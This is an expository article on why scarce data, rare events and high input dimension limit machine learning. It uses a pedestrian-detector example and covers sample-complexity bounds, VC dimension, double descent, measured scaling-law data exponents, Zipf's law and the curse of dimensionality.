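# Data scarcity, rare events and high dimension as limits on learning from data

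## Samples, error, dimension and rarity

Machine learning fits a computer model to examples so that the model gives useful answers on new cases. It works well when examples are plentiful and new cases resemble them, but badly when the examples are too few for the model's flexibility, when the inputs can vary in more ways than any dataset can cover, or when the cases that matter most rarely occur. These three problems have separate names and largely separate literatures, but they tend to occur together, and each makes the others worse.

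One example is a pedestrian detector, which takes an image from a car's camera and reports whether the image shows a person. The numbers below are invented and only illustrate how the quantities relate.

### Training data, loss and error

To build the detector, engineers collect images and have people label each one "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". They fit the model to some of these images, called the training data, and test the finished model on the others, called the test data. They keep the two sets separate because a flexible model can reproduce the training labels by storing them, and its score on the training images then doesn't show how well it will work on a new street.

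A loss function turns a mistake into a number. For a yes-or-no task, the simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. For a numerical prediction, such as the distance to the person, the usual loss is the squared difference between prediction and truth. The average loss over the training data is the training error. The engineers want to know the generalisation error, which is the expected error on new cases from the same source as the training data. Computing it exactly would take every image the cameras could ever record, so they estimate it with the average loss on the test data.

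In the standard account, set out in the textbook chapter *Foundations of Supervised Learning*, "same source" means that one fixed probability distribution, unknown to the learner, generates all past and future examples, and that each draw is independent of the rest. The chapter presents this as a simplifying assumption and notes that many algorithms give useful results without it. Consecutive frames of camera video are far from independent because they show the same person in the same coat. A million frames at 30 per second cover a little over nine hours of driving, and they hold much less information than a million images from separate occasions.

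The source can also change. A detector trained on images from Phoenix in summer and then used in cars in Oslo in winter meets conditions absent from its training data. Such a difference between the source of the training data and the conditions of use is called a distribution shift. A low generalisation error does not guarantee good performance under a distribution shift, because generalisation error is defined for a fixed source.

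Some error remains however good the model is. A dark blur at 80 metres may be a person or a post, so near-identical images will carry different labels. Statisticians call the lowest attainable error the Bayes error. *Effective Frontiers* (2026), a theoretical paper on how loss falls as models and datasets grow, defines the reducible loss as total test loss minus this floor. More data or a better model could remove this part of the loss.

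### Power laws and the data exponent

Much of the evidence about data and error takes the form of power laws. A power law is a relation y = C·x^(−p), with C and p constant. Multiplying x by k therefore multiplies y by k^(−p), whatever the starting value of x. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log C − p·log x, so a power law appears as a straight line with slope −p on a chart where each step along either axis is a tenfold increase.

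Suppose the detector's reducible loss is 0.8 with 1,000 training images, 0.4 with 4,000 and 0.2 with 16,000. Each quadrupling of the data halves the loss, so the power-law exponent is log 2 divided by log 4, or 0.5. Three points over a factor of 16 are weak evidence for a power law, because many curves look straight over a short stretch of a log-log plot. Convincing evidence requires a line that stays straight over several factors of ten.

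For learning from data the usual formula is

L(n) = L∞ + A·n^(−α),

where n is the number of training examples, L∞ is the irreducible floor and A·n^(−α) is the reducible loss. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) used this "power law plus constant" for models of images and video, and it has stayed in use. The exponent α is the data exponent, and small differences in it have large consequences. With α = 0.5, halving the reducible loss takes 4 times the data. With α = 0.25 it takes 16 times, and with α = 0.1 it takes 1,024 times.

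Only the reducible loss follows a straight line on log-log axes. The total loss bends as it nears the floor, so a line fitted to the total is too flat. With a floor of 2.0, a reducible loss of 1.0 and α = 0.1, ten times more data lowers the total from 3.0 to about 2.79. The slope between those two totals would give an exponent near 0.03. Published exponents are therefore comparable only if the fits treat the floor in the same way, and not all do. *Scaling Learned Image Compression Models up to 1 Billion* (2025), for instance, writes out the two-part formula but fits a single power-law term to the test loss.

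### The long tail and the Zipf exponent

Power laws also describe how often different kinds of thing occur, as in the classic case of words. Zipf (1945), in *The Repetition of Words, Time-Perspective, and Semantic Balance*, used an index of James Joyce's *Ulysses* that lists 29,899 different words in 260,430 running words. On logarithmic axes, a plot of each word's frequency against its rank, from most to least common, lies close to a line with slope −1, which means that rank times frequency is roughly constant. The word at rank 100 occurs 265 times, so the word at rank 1,000 should occur about 26 times.

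The law is named after George Kingsley Zipf, a Harvard linguist, but he credited early versions to J. B. Estoup and E. U. Condon. Estoup, a French stenographer, studied how fast new words appear in successive samples of text. Condon, an American physicist, published the rank-frequency graph and its equation in 1928.

*Ulysses* also has a long tail, meaning many kinds of case that are each rare but together make up a substantial share of what occurs. Words that appear 24 times or fewer account for 76,764 of the running words, or 29% of the book. By the rank-times-frequency rule, only about 1,060 different words should appear more than 24 times, so nearly 29,000 different words make up that 29% and appear fewer than three times each on average.

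The general form says that the k-th most common kind of case has probability proportional to k^(−z), where z is the Zipf exponent. The nearer z is to 1, the heavier the tail. With an endless list of kinds and z = 2, the kinds beyond the thousandth hold 0.06% of all probability. With z = 1.5 they hold 2.4%, and with z = 1.1 they hold 47%. (On an endless list the probabilities can sum to one only if z exceeds 1. A finite vocabulary like Joyce's can have z = 1.)

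The two exponents are easy to confuse, partly because *Effective Frontiers* writes α for the Zipf exponent, while most papers on scaling use that letter for the data exponent. Here z, the Zipf exponent, describes the world that produces the data, and α, the data exponent, describes how quickly a model improves with more data. The two may well be connected. *Effective Frontiers* traces the power law in the loss to the power law in the data. It argues that a growing dataset covers rarer and rarer kinds but always leaves some uncovered. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, offer another possible explanation, calculating the data exponent of language models from two properties of text other than word frequency: how fast the correlation between words fades with the distance between them, and how fast uncertainty about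 the next word falls as the preceding context gets longer.

Zipf's law is an approximation, and it is least accurate in the tail. Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, tested three versions of the law on more than 30,000 English texts. One version fitted somewhat over 40% of them across the whole range of frequencies, which is impressive for such a simple formula. *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's Laws* describes a second, steeper slope for very infrequent words in large collections of text, with an exponent above two. Estimating the weight of rare cases by extending the line from common ones could therefore give badly wrong results.

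### Three limits in one detector

Suppose first that the engineers have only 300 images and a model with a million adjustable numbers. Many settings of those numbers will fit all 300 labels, including some that rely on coincidences in the images. If the photographers found most of their pedestrians in the early morning, the rule "long shadows mean a person" fits the data, but a detector that uses it fails on people in ordinary light. Adding more images fixes this, and they need not be specially chosen, because with enough of them the coincidences no longer match the labels. A learner's sample complexity is the number of examples it needs to reach a stated error with a stated confidence, and it generally rises with the model's flexibility.

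If the engineers now have a million images and describe each scene by 10 levels of light, 10 kinds of weather, 20 kinds of clothing, 20 poses, 10 distances and 10 backgrounds, there are 4 million possible combinations. Even if they spread their images perfectly, three quarters of the combinations would have no image, although each individual value, such as a pose or a kind of weather, would have at least 50,000. Adding another condition with 10 values would raise the count to 40 million, and collecting more images cannot keep pace with this growth. The detector therefore has to apply what it learns about rain from one coat and one pose to all the others, and whether it can depends on the regularities in the images and the design of the model.

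This limit comes from the dimension d of an input, which is the number of coordinates that describe it. It is six for the list of conditions above but 20,000 for a grey image of 200 by 100 pixels. The figures differ so much because pixels do not vary independently; for example, thousands darken together when the light fades. The number of independent ways in which real inputs vary is the intrinsic dimension, which is often far below d. The mathematician Richard Bellman coined the phrase "curse of dimensionality" in the 1950s, while working on methods for optimising a sequence of decisions. In his problems, the computing resources a procedure needed grew exponentially with the number of variables, as the count of scenes did.

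The last example is a person lying in the road. The scene can be simple, with plain clothes on dry, plain asphalt at noon. But if only one image in 100,000 shows it, the million images contain about ten examples, and the engineers would have to record 100 million to get a thousand. The ordinary images also far outweigh those ten during fitting. The engineers can instead put a dummy on a test track and photograph it a thousand times. They had no such remedy for the 4 million combinations, and it works here only because they already know which case to stage.

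Liu and Feng (2024) gave this last difficulty its own name in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. They complain that people who work on self-driving cars speak of a "long-tail challenge" without defining it, and they argue that the problem is the rarity of dangerous events in a space with a great many variables, not the exact shape of the distribution. They seem to be right about any single dangerous case. A person lying in the road is equally hard to learn whether all the other rare cases add up to 1% of driving or to 40%. The weight of the tail matters when estimating how much of a system's total error comes from rare cases taken together.

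### How the limits combine

The probabilities of independent conditions multiply, so a combination of common conditions can be rare. If dusk, rain, dark clothing, a crouching pose, a partly hidden body and glare on the lens each occur independently in one image out of ten, all six occur together in one image out of a million.

| Images in the dataset | Images showing any one condition | Expected images showing all six | Chance that no image shows all six |
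|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 99% |

Each condition in the table has a reasonable number of images on its own, so an engineer who checked the dataset for dusk, then for rain, then for dark clothing would find nothing missing, even though few or none of the images combine all three. Real conditions are not independent, so some combinations, such as rain and dark skies, are more common than multiplying their frequencies suggests, and others are rarer. A small dataset still loses the rare combinations first, and the number of rare combinations grows with the number of conditions that matter. Liu and Feng describe the same compounding in driving, where weather, road type and the behaviour of other road users all vary at once.

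### Low average error, high error on rare cases

Generalisation error averages a model's error over all kinds of case, weighted by how often each kind occurs. If kind k has probability p_k and the model's error on it is e_k, the overall error is the sum of p_k·e_k over all kinds. Suppose a detector is wrong on 1% of ordinary images and misses every person lying in the road. If one image in 100,000 shows such a person, its overall error is 1.001%. A detector with the same error on ordinary images that never missed a person lying in the road would have an overall error of 0.99999%. The difference is too small for engineers to choose reliably between the two detectors on overall error.

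The average behaves this way because the simple loss counts all mistakes equally. Engineers can choose another loss that counts missing a person on the ground a thousand times as much as an ordinary error. The misses then add a percentage point to the average, a noticeable amount. But the penalty applies only if the test data contain such a case, and a random test set of 10,000 images has a 90% chance of containing none.

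## Why flexible models need many examples

Statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how many examples a learner needs, has formulas for how this number, called the sample complexity, rises with a model's flexibility. The simplest formula measures flexibility by the number of candidate models.

### Counting the candidate models

Suppose a learner chooses from a finite set H of |H| candidate models, one of which labels every possible input correctly. The learner receives n independent labelled examples and picks any candidate that fits them all. It may pick a bad model that fits the examples by luck.

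Call a model bad if its error on new cases exceeds ε. A bad model gets one random example right with probability below 1 − ε, so it gets all n right with probability below (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most |H| bad models, and the chance that any of them fits all the examples is at most the sum of their separate chances, |H|·e^(−εn). Requiring this sum to be no more than δ, the acceptable probability of failure, gives

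n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

A model with 1,000 parameters (adjustable numbers), each stored in 16 bits, has 2^16,000 possible settings, so ln|H| is about 11,090. For an error of at most 1% (ε = 0.01) with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the formula gives (11,090 + 3)/0.01, or about 1.1 million examples. Almost all of that total comes from the model's flexibility. Raising the confidence to 99.9999% adds only about 1,100 examples, while increasing the number of parameters to a billion raises the total to about 1.1 trillion.

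A perfect model rarely exists, because near-identical images can carry different labels. If we don't assume one exists, Hoeffding's inequality gives n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(2/δ))/(2ε²) as the number of examples sufficient for every candidate's training error to lie within ε of its true error. The 1,000-parameter model then needs about 55 million examples, and halving ε now quadruples the number needed instead of doubling it.

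### VC dimension

If the parameters can be any real numbers, H is infinite and counting its models doesn't help. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis instead counted the different ways the models in H can label the training examples. Two models that give the same labels to all the training examples count as one, however much their parameters differ.

A set of models shatters a group of points if, for every way of labelling the points yes or no, some model in the set produces that labelling. The set's VC dimension is the size of the largest group it can shatter. Straight lines in a plane can shatter the three corners of a triangle but no group of four points, so their VC dimension is 3. For example, no line separates one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other. Flat boundaries in d dimensions have a VC dimension of d + 1, which is 20,001 for the pedestrian detector's 20,000-pixel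 images.

Once the number of examples n exceeds the VC dimension v, a measure of the models' flexibility, the models can label those examples in at most (en/v)^v ways. With v = 10 and n = 1,000, that is about 10^24 of the roughly 10^301 possible labellings, so a bad model is unlikely to fit by luck. The number of examples that is enough to learn from grows roughly in proportion to v/ε, where ε is the error rate allowed, with an extra logarithmic factor.

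A model's VC dimension can differ greatly from its number of parameters. The rule "yes if sin(ax) is positive" has one parameter, a, but an infinite VC dimension, because a fast enough wave can match any labels on suitably placed points. For neural networks, though, the VC bounds depend on the number of parameters, and Bisla, Saridena and Choromanska conclude in *A Theoretical-Empirical Approach to Estimating Sample Complexity of DNNs* that such bounds are not useful for networks of practical size.

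### Why learning needs assumptions

Both bounds start from a restricted set of models. The no-free-lunch theorem, usually associated with the computer scientist David Wolpert, shows that data alone cannot identify a good rule when every possible rule is allowed.

Suppose each input has 20 yes-or-no features, giving 1,048,576 possible inputs, and a rule labels each one "yes" or "no". A learner has the correct labels for 500,000 of them. Of the rules that agree with those labels, exactly half assign "yes" to any given remaining input. If all rules are equally likely, every learning method is therefore right on half of the remaining inputs on average. A method that does better than this on some rules must do worse on others.

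The counting bound leads to the same conclusion. For the set of all rules, ln|H| is about 727,000, and reaching an error of 1% would take about 73 million examples, roughly 70 times the number of possible inputs.

The theorem describes the world poorly because it assumes that all rules are equally likely. Nearly all of those rules look like a list of coin tosses, but real labels have structure. For example, a picture of a pedestrian still shows a pedestrian after one pixel darkens. The theorem shows that successful learning depends on some assumption about which rules are more plausible, not that learning fails in practice. The learner must have this assumption, called the inductive bias, before it can draw any conclusions from the data.

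### Networks that fit random labels

Deep networks, which pass an input through many layers of simple units, often have far more parameters than training examples. Many generalise well, even though they should generalise badly according to the bounds above.

An experiment shows where the bounds fail. Researchers train a network on images that have each been given a random label. Bisla and colleagues cite the finding that deep networks can fit any set of random labels. With ten classes, this network has zero training error and 90% error on new images, which is no better than guessing. The same network, trained on the correct labels, can also reach zero training error and still do well on new images.

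A bound that depends only on which models the network could represent has the same value for correct labels as for random ones. Random labels produce a gap of 90 percentage points between training and test error, so the bound must be at least that large to be valid. This makes it useless for predicting the gap with correct labels. A better bound has to take account of the correct labels, or of which solution training finds among the many that fit the data.

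### Double descent

In many cases, test error falls, rises and then falls again as a model becomes more flexible. Researchers call this pattern double descent. The error peaks near the point where the model can only just fit every training label. Textbooks long described only the first fall and the rise.

The need for many examples already appears in linear regression, where exact formulas exist. In this example, the model has 100 parameters, and its inputs are 100 independent, normally distributed numbers. The signal and the noise in the labels each have a variance of 1. When many parameter settings fit the data perfectly, the method picks the one with the smallest sum of squared parameters. The table gives the expected squared error in predicting the signal. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1.

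| Training examples | Error due to noise | Error due to signal not yet learned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0.50 | 1.52 |
| 90 | 10.0 | 0.10 | 10.1 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 0 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |

Going from 50 examples to 90 makes the model much worse. With about as many examples as parameters, very few parameter settings fit the labels exactly, and those that do need large parameters to reproduce the noise. With far fewer examples than parameters, many settings fit, and the one with the smallest parameters spreads the effect of the noise across many of them. Likewise, with the data fixed at 100 examples, the error due to noise is about 11 for a model with 110 parameters but 0.1 for one with 1,100, though the larger model can still miss much of the signal. A penalty on large parameters reduces the peak in error that occurs when the numbers of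 examples and parameters are close.

A single power law cannot describe a curve that rises and falls. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) lists a "broken" power law that can, using three extra parameters for each bend.

### Measuring complexity without counting parameters

In the regression example, the size of the parameters mattered as well as their number. Several newer bounds therefore depend on the complexity of the solution that training finds, not of everything the network could represent.

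One version needs only a small change to the counting argument. Before seeing any data, the engineers assign each model h a probability P(h), with higher values for models they consider more plausible. They then divide the allowed failure probability δ among the models in proportion to P(h), and the same steps give

n ≥ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

for whichever model h the learner picks. Equal probabilities give back the old bound. If the engineers instead give higher probability to models with short descriptions, a network that compresses to k bits counts as having k bits, however many parameters it has. A billion-parameter network that compressed to a million bits would need about 69 million examples instead of 1.1 trillion. Few networks are likely to compress that far, and the engineers must choose the compression scheme without looking at the training data. Bisla and colleagues consider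 a more general family of bounds of this type, known as PAC-Bayes bounds, still too loose for studying how much data real networks need.

In their own method, they assume that a network fits its training data perfectly, and that its chance of error on a new case grows with the distance to the nearest training example, measured in the network's internal features. The error then falls as n^(−1/m), where n is the number of training examples and m is the number of dimensions those features need. In their experiments, m never exceeded 4. Engineers can check the resulting estimate against real learning curves, but it comes without the guarantee and depends on the error model being right.

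### How fast theory allows the error to fall

Other theorists have kept the guarantees but limited the size of the parameters. Golestaneh, Taheri and Lederer (2024), in *How many samples are needed to train a deep neural network?*, studied networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. They assumed that the inputs are normally distributed, that the labels come from an unknown ReLU network plus normally distributed noise, and that the absolute values of the network's parameters add up to no more than a fixed limit. They proved that, for every learning method, there is such a network for which the expected squared error is at least a constant times √(ln(d)/n), where d is the dimension of the input and n is the number of training examples.

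Under these assumptions the error falls no faster than 1/√n, so halving it takes at least four times the data. In ordinary least-squares regression the error falls as 1/n, so doubling the data halves it. The dimension has little effect on the bound, which grows by a factor of only 1.4 when the number of input coordinates rises from 100 to 10,000.

Golestaneh and colleagues (ICLR 2025) also trained networks on three image datasets and one of Californian house prices. In every case, a curve of the form c + a/√n fitted the test error better than c + b/n. They compared only these two forms, so an exponent of 0.3 or 0.4 might have fitted better still. The theorem holds only "for d large enough", and in the proof the required dimension grows roughly as √n, so it doesn't describe what happens when the amount of data grows without limit while the input dimension stays fixed.

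Other assumptions give other rates. *How Much Over-parameterization Is Sufficient to Learn Deep ReLU Networks?* (2019) derived a classification error that falls about as fast as 1/n if a network close to its random starting point can fit the data with very little loss. *Generalization Error Bounds of Gradient Descent for Learning Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) guaranteed an error of ε from about 1/ε⁴ examples, a much slower rate of n^(−1/4). The two results are compatible because they concern different tasks and different kinds of target.

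Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, use "curse of details" to describe a difficulty for theorists. The network's design, the data and the training procedure all affect performance, so an exact theory that accounts for everything is unlikely. They therefore estimate only roughly how the threshold number of examples, at which learning becomes possible, grows with quantities such as the input dimension.

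One analysis is based on the probability that a network with random parameters already matches the target. Up to a constant, the data threshold is at least minus the logarithm of that probability. This closely resembles the counting bound, because if |H| models are equally probable and one is right, minus the logarithm of its probability is ln|H|. The method cannot give the exact probability for most networks, so it compares several patterns that the network's units might form and uses the one that needs the least data.

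In one example, a three-layer network learns a cubic function that depends on a single direction in a d-dimensional input. If the inner layers keep their random features, the threshold number of examples grows as d³. If some units specialise on the relevant direction and the layers widen in proportion to d, it grows only as d. Going from 100 to 1,000 dimensions then multiplies the data by 10 instead of 1,000. Simulations by Rubin and colleagues agreed with the slower growth. But the derivation is heuristic, and the example uses random Gaussian inputs, which are much simpler than images or text. Rubin and colleagues also warn that their lower bound can become uninformative when the network overfits. Still, the example shows how two networks with the same number of parameters could need very different amounts of data.

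### Measured data exponents

Engineers who need a number usually measure it. They train models on datasets of increasing size and fit the formula from the previous section, in which the reducible loss is A·n^(−α). Doubling the data multiplies the reducible loss by 2^(−α), a conversion that *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) applies to insurance data. To halve the reducible loss, the data must grow by a factor k for which k^(−α) = 1/2, so

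k = 2^(1/α).

The best-known measurements are for language models, which predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Their loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text and found a data exponent of about 0.095. That gives k ≈ 1,500. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models on 5 to 500 billion tokens and fitted

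L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/n^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and n the number of tokens. With α = 0.28, k is about 12. This work is often called "Chinchilla", after the model that the team trained to test its predictions.

Much of the difference between 1,500 and 12 probably comes from the floor. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a power law without one, so their exponent describes the total loss. For a very large model, a straight line on log-log axes between the Chinchilla formula's total losses at 22 million and 23 billion tokens has a slope of about 0.12, not far from 0.095. This comparison applies the formula well below the range of its data, and the two teams used different text. The factor of 1,500 is also the increase in data needed to halve the total loss, which may be impossible, because with a floor of 1.69 no amount of data can reduce a loss of 3.0 to 1.5.

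Later work has revised the Chinchilla exponent upwards. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) refitted the formula to 240 of the original data points and obtained 0.366, with a standard error of 0.02. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) used nearly the same points, but left out those with the least training and treated the networks' width and depth separately. It reports 0.34, close to the one third that its theory predicts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) counted parameters in three different ways and found no meaningful change in the fit. For computer code, *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) found an exponent of 0.298 from 117 training runs.

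| Fit | Data exponent α | Factor of data that halves the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, web text | 0.095 | 1,500 (total loss) |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, mixed text | 0.28 | 12 |
| *Chinchilla Scaling*, refit | 0.366 | 7 |
| *Neural Scaling Universality*, refit | 0.34 | 8 |
| *Scaling Laws for Code* | 0.298 | 10 |

In every row after the first, the factors apply only to the part of the loss that depends on data. Even a factor of 7 is a lot for a developer who already uses much of the finite stock of human text.

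The exponents also depend on the chosen formula. *Scaling Laws for Code* tried a second formula, called Farseer, in which the data exponent varies with the size of the model. It fitted slightly better, with an average error of 0.82% against 1.03%. Its exponent is about 0.33 for a model with 300 million parameters and 0.20 for one with 3 billion, which correspond to factors of roughly 8 and 35. Farseer also implies that the loss has no floor, whereas the Chinchilla formula puts the floor for code at about 0.22. Two formulas that fit the same runs almost equally well can give very different forecasts far outside the data.

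Published margins of error can mislead too. Hoffmann and colleagues used their fit to derive the exponent for how fast the number of parameters should grow with the computing budget, and reported a confidence interval about 0.001 wide. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered 115 data points from a published chart and found an interval about 0.045 wide. It reproduced the narrow interval by starting every repeat of the fit from the same finished solution, a common shortcut. The central estimate remained about 0.5. It seems best to treat a scaling law as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) does, as a local description of measurements and not a universal theorem.

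### Average loss and rare cases

Rare failures barely change a language model's average loss, just as they barely changed the pedestrian detector's overall error. Suppose one token in 100,000 is of some rare kind, and the model's loss on those tokens is 10 when it could be 2. Reducing it to 2 would lower the average loss by 0.00008. By the Chinchilla formula, going from one trillion to two trillion training tokens lowers the average by about 0.03, some 350 times as much, so nobody could tell from the loss curve whether the model had learned the rare kind.

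Kaplan and colleagues also tested their models on text from other sources, including books and Wikipedia. The loss on this text was higher than on web text by a roughly constant amount, and the two fell together. This is good evidence that the gains carry over to other common kinds of text, but these losses are also averages.

The theoretical guarantees also limit only the average error, so a model can satisfy them and still fail on every case of a rare kind. To rule out complete failure on a kind of case that occurs once in 100,000, ε in the counting bound must be below 0.00001. For the model with 1,000 parameters, this raises the number of examples required from 1.1 million to 1.1 billion.

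## How each added dimension raises the data requirement

Some of the bounds in the previous section barely depended on the input dimension d, because they limited the size of the network's parameters. But a learner that assumes only that similar inputs have similar labels needs training examples close to every new case, and the number required grows very quickly with d.

### Neighbourhoods in high dimensions

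When training examples are spread evenly over a cube with d coordinates, each between 0 and 1, a learner can predict the label at a point by averaging the labels in a smaller cube around it. To hold a fraction r of the examples, the smaller cube needs an edge of r^(1/d). For 1% of the examples, the edge is 0.1 in two dimensions, 0.63 in 10 and 0.955 in 100. In 100 dimensions, the "nearby" 1% therefore spans almost the whole range of every coordinate. Averaging fewer examples hardly helps, since a cube with one millionth of them still has an edge of 0.87.

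Most of the cube's volume also lies near its surface. In 10 dimensions, 65% of points are within 0.05 of a face, and in 100 dimensions 99.997% are. Near a face the learner has examples on only one side, so it has to extrapolate, which is less reliable than interpolating.

### Concentration of distances

In high dimensions, the nearest example may also be almost as far away as the farthest. The squared distance between two random points in the unit cube is a sum of d independent terms, so its average grows in proportion to d, but its standard deviation grows only as √d. The standard deviation of the distance itself stays near 0.24 in any number of dimensions, while the average rises from 0.33 in one dimension to about 4.1 in 100 and 41 in 10,000.

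Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, gave a general condition for this effect. If the variance of the distance divided by the square of its average tends to zero as d grows, with the number of examples fixed, the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest tends to 1. In their simulations with a million evenly spread points, the ratio was about 10 million in one dimension, about 10 in 10 dimensions and 4 in 20 dimensions.

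Distances can concentrate, or become nearly equal, even when the coordinates depend on each other. Beyer and colleagues generated points in which each coordinate included half of the one before it, and distances concentrated almost as fast as with independent coordinates. Distances did not concentrate when the points lay on a flat two-dimensional surface inside the larger space, however many coordinates there were. A nearest neighbour can also stay distinct when the data form tight clusters and each new case falls inside one of them.

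Durrant and Kabán, in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*, proved the converse, that with enough examples, distances concentrate only if the relative variance tends to zero. They applied this to measurements that combine a few hidden factors with independent noise. If a fixed share of the measurements responds to the factors, distances stay spread out however many measurements there are. Distances concentrate if engineers keep adding measurements that contain only noise, so that the informative share shrinks towards zero. This suggests that the number of measurements is a poor guide to whether distances in a dataset concentrate. Engineers can check directly by computing the distances from a sample of new cases to the training examples.

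Beyer and colleagues ran nearest-neighbour searches on about 13,500 images, each described by 64 numbers summarising its colours. In 15% of the searches, at least half of the images lay within three times the distance to the nearest one. There was still some contrast between near and far images, but it was much weaker than in two or three dimensions.

Calling the nearest neighbour meaningless once distances concentrate seems too strong for classification. Suppose the averages of two classes differ by 0.3 in each of 10,000 independent measurements, and each measurement has a standard deviation of 1 within a class. Two members of the same class lie about 141 apart, and members of different classes about 145 apart. The difference is only 2%, but individual distances vary by about 1 around those averages. With a hundred examples of each class, the example nearest to a new point almost always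 has the right label.

### The covering argument

Concentration is a problem for methods that compare distances, but a separate argument applies to every learning method. Suppose the label is a number, and the learner knows only that it changes by at most 1 per unit of distance (a 1-Lipschitz function). The learner has to predict the label everywhere to within ε.

The cube can be divided into (1/(2ε))^d boxes with edges of length 2ε. Suppose that in each box the function is zero at the walls and either rises to +ε or falls to −ε at the centre. Every pattern of rises and falls satisfies the limit on the rate of change, so an example in one box gives no information about the others. In a box with no example, the function could rise or fall, and any prediction at the centre is wrong by at least ε in one of the two cases. The learner therefore needs at least one example in every box to guarantee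 an error below ε.

Conversely, one noiseless example in every box with edges of length ε/√d is enough, because every point then lies within ε of an example. For a fixed dimension d, both counts grow in proportion to (1/ε)^d as ε shrinks. With ε = 0.05, the lower count is 100 examples in two dimensions, 10 billion in 10 and 10^100 in 100. *Foundations of Supervised Learning* points out that even a modest number of dimensions can require more examples than the number of atoms in the universe, usually estimated at about 10^80.

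*Lecture-16*, notes on nearest-neighbour methods from the Indian Institute of Science, gives a version of this result for yes-or-no labels. A grid of points spaced 1/c apart in the d-dimensional unit cube has (c + 1)^d points. Any labelling of these points is compatible with a rate of change of at most c, so the no-free-lunch theorem applies. For every learning method, some labelling keeps the error above 25% if the number of examples is at most half the number of grid points. With c = 4, half the grid is 4.9 million points in 10 dimensions and 48 trillion in 20.

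Random examples do worse than carefully placed ones because some boxes get several examples and others get none. IISc shows that, with r boxes and n random examples, the empty boxes hold at most r/(e·n) of the probability on average, where e is about 2.72. This limit is 37% with as many examples as boxes, and 3.7% with ten times as many.

### Stone's rate

Real labels contain noise, so a learner has to average several examples in each box. Wider boxes contain more examples, which reduces the noise in the average, but the function varies more inside them. With n examples in d dimensions, a box with edges of length h contains about n·h^d examples, so the noise contributes a squared error of about 1/(n·h^d), and the variation contributes about h². The total is smallest when the two are roughly equal, at h = n^(−1/(2+d)), and the squared error is then about n^(−2/(2+d)).

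Smoother functions allow faster learning. The smoothness s is, roughly, the number of times one can differentiate the function before the result stops being bounded. With s = 1 the slope is limited, and with s = 2 the rate at which the slope changes is limited too. A learner can use this by fitting a sloping or curved surface in each box instead of a constant. The error from variation falls to about h^(2s), and the same balance gives a squared error of about

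n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, proved that the best possible rate for estimating functions of smoothness s in d dimensions is a squared error proportional to n^(−α), where n is the number of samples and α = 2s/(2s+d). In scaling laws, α is called the data exponent. At this rate, cutting the squared error by a factor of ten takes 10^((2s+d)/(2s)) times as much data.

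| Dimension d | Data exponent for s = 1 | Extra data for a tenth of the error, s = 1 | The same for s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 100 times | 32 times |
| 10 | 0.17 | 1 million times | 3,200 times |
| 100 | 0.02 | 10^51 times | 10^26 times |

*The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) solves the formula for the highest dimension that a fixed number of examples can support. For a squared error of 0.01 with s = 1, and ignoring constant factors, a billion examples are enough for 7 dimensions, but three more dimensions require a thousand times as many, or a trillion.

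These figures describe the worst case, since Stone's rate gives the error of the best method on the function of a given smoothness that is hardest for it. Most real tasks are probably much easier. The language models in the previous section had data exponents of around 0.3, even though their inputs can contain thousands of tokens. The comparison is loose, because text is not a smooth function of coordinates and the loss is different, but with an exponent of 0.02 or less, more data would have barely improved these models.

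### How much smoothness helps

By the formula, if a function has s = d/2 bounded derivatives, cutting the error to a tenth takes only 100 times the data in any dimension. But in 100 dimensions the function would need 50 bounded derivatives, and *Foundations of Supervised Learning* describes it as unrealistic to expect smoothness comparable to the dimension.

*Approximation of Functions* (2026) describes a class of infinitely smooth functions for which the number of samples needed for accuracy at every point still grows exponentially with the dimension d. This is compatible with a fast rate, because a rate describes how the error falls as the number of samples n grows in a fixed dimension and leaves out the constant in front. *Sampling from Arbitrary Functions via PSD Models* (2021) explains that once the smoothness reaches d, the dimension drops out of the exponent, but the constant can still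 be exponential in d. In that case, the learner needs an enormous number of examples before its predictions are useful, but improves quickly after that.

Cabannes and Vigogna (2023), in *How many samples are needed to leverage smoothness?*, argue that a learner needs examples close to one another to benefit from smoothness, because it has to estimate high-order derivatives and can't do so from isolated points. A general fourth-degree polynomial in 100 variables, for instance, has about 4.6 million coefficients, so fitting one freely in a single small box would take at least that many examples in that box. Cabannes and Vigogna also argue that performance in practice depends largely on the constants in the error bounds and on the stage before the error begins to fall at the fast rate.

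### Combinations of conditions

Many inputs can be described by conditions that either hold or don't, such as rain, glare or a partly hidden body in the pedestrian detector's images. Twenty such conditions make 1,048,576 combinations, and each further condition doubles the number. If the right answer for one combination gives no information about the others, the learner needs an example of every combination.

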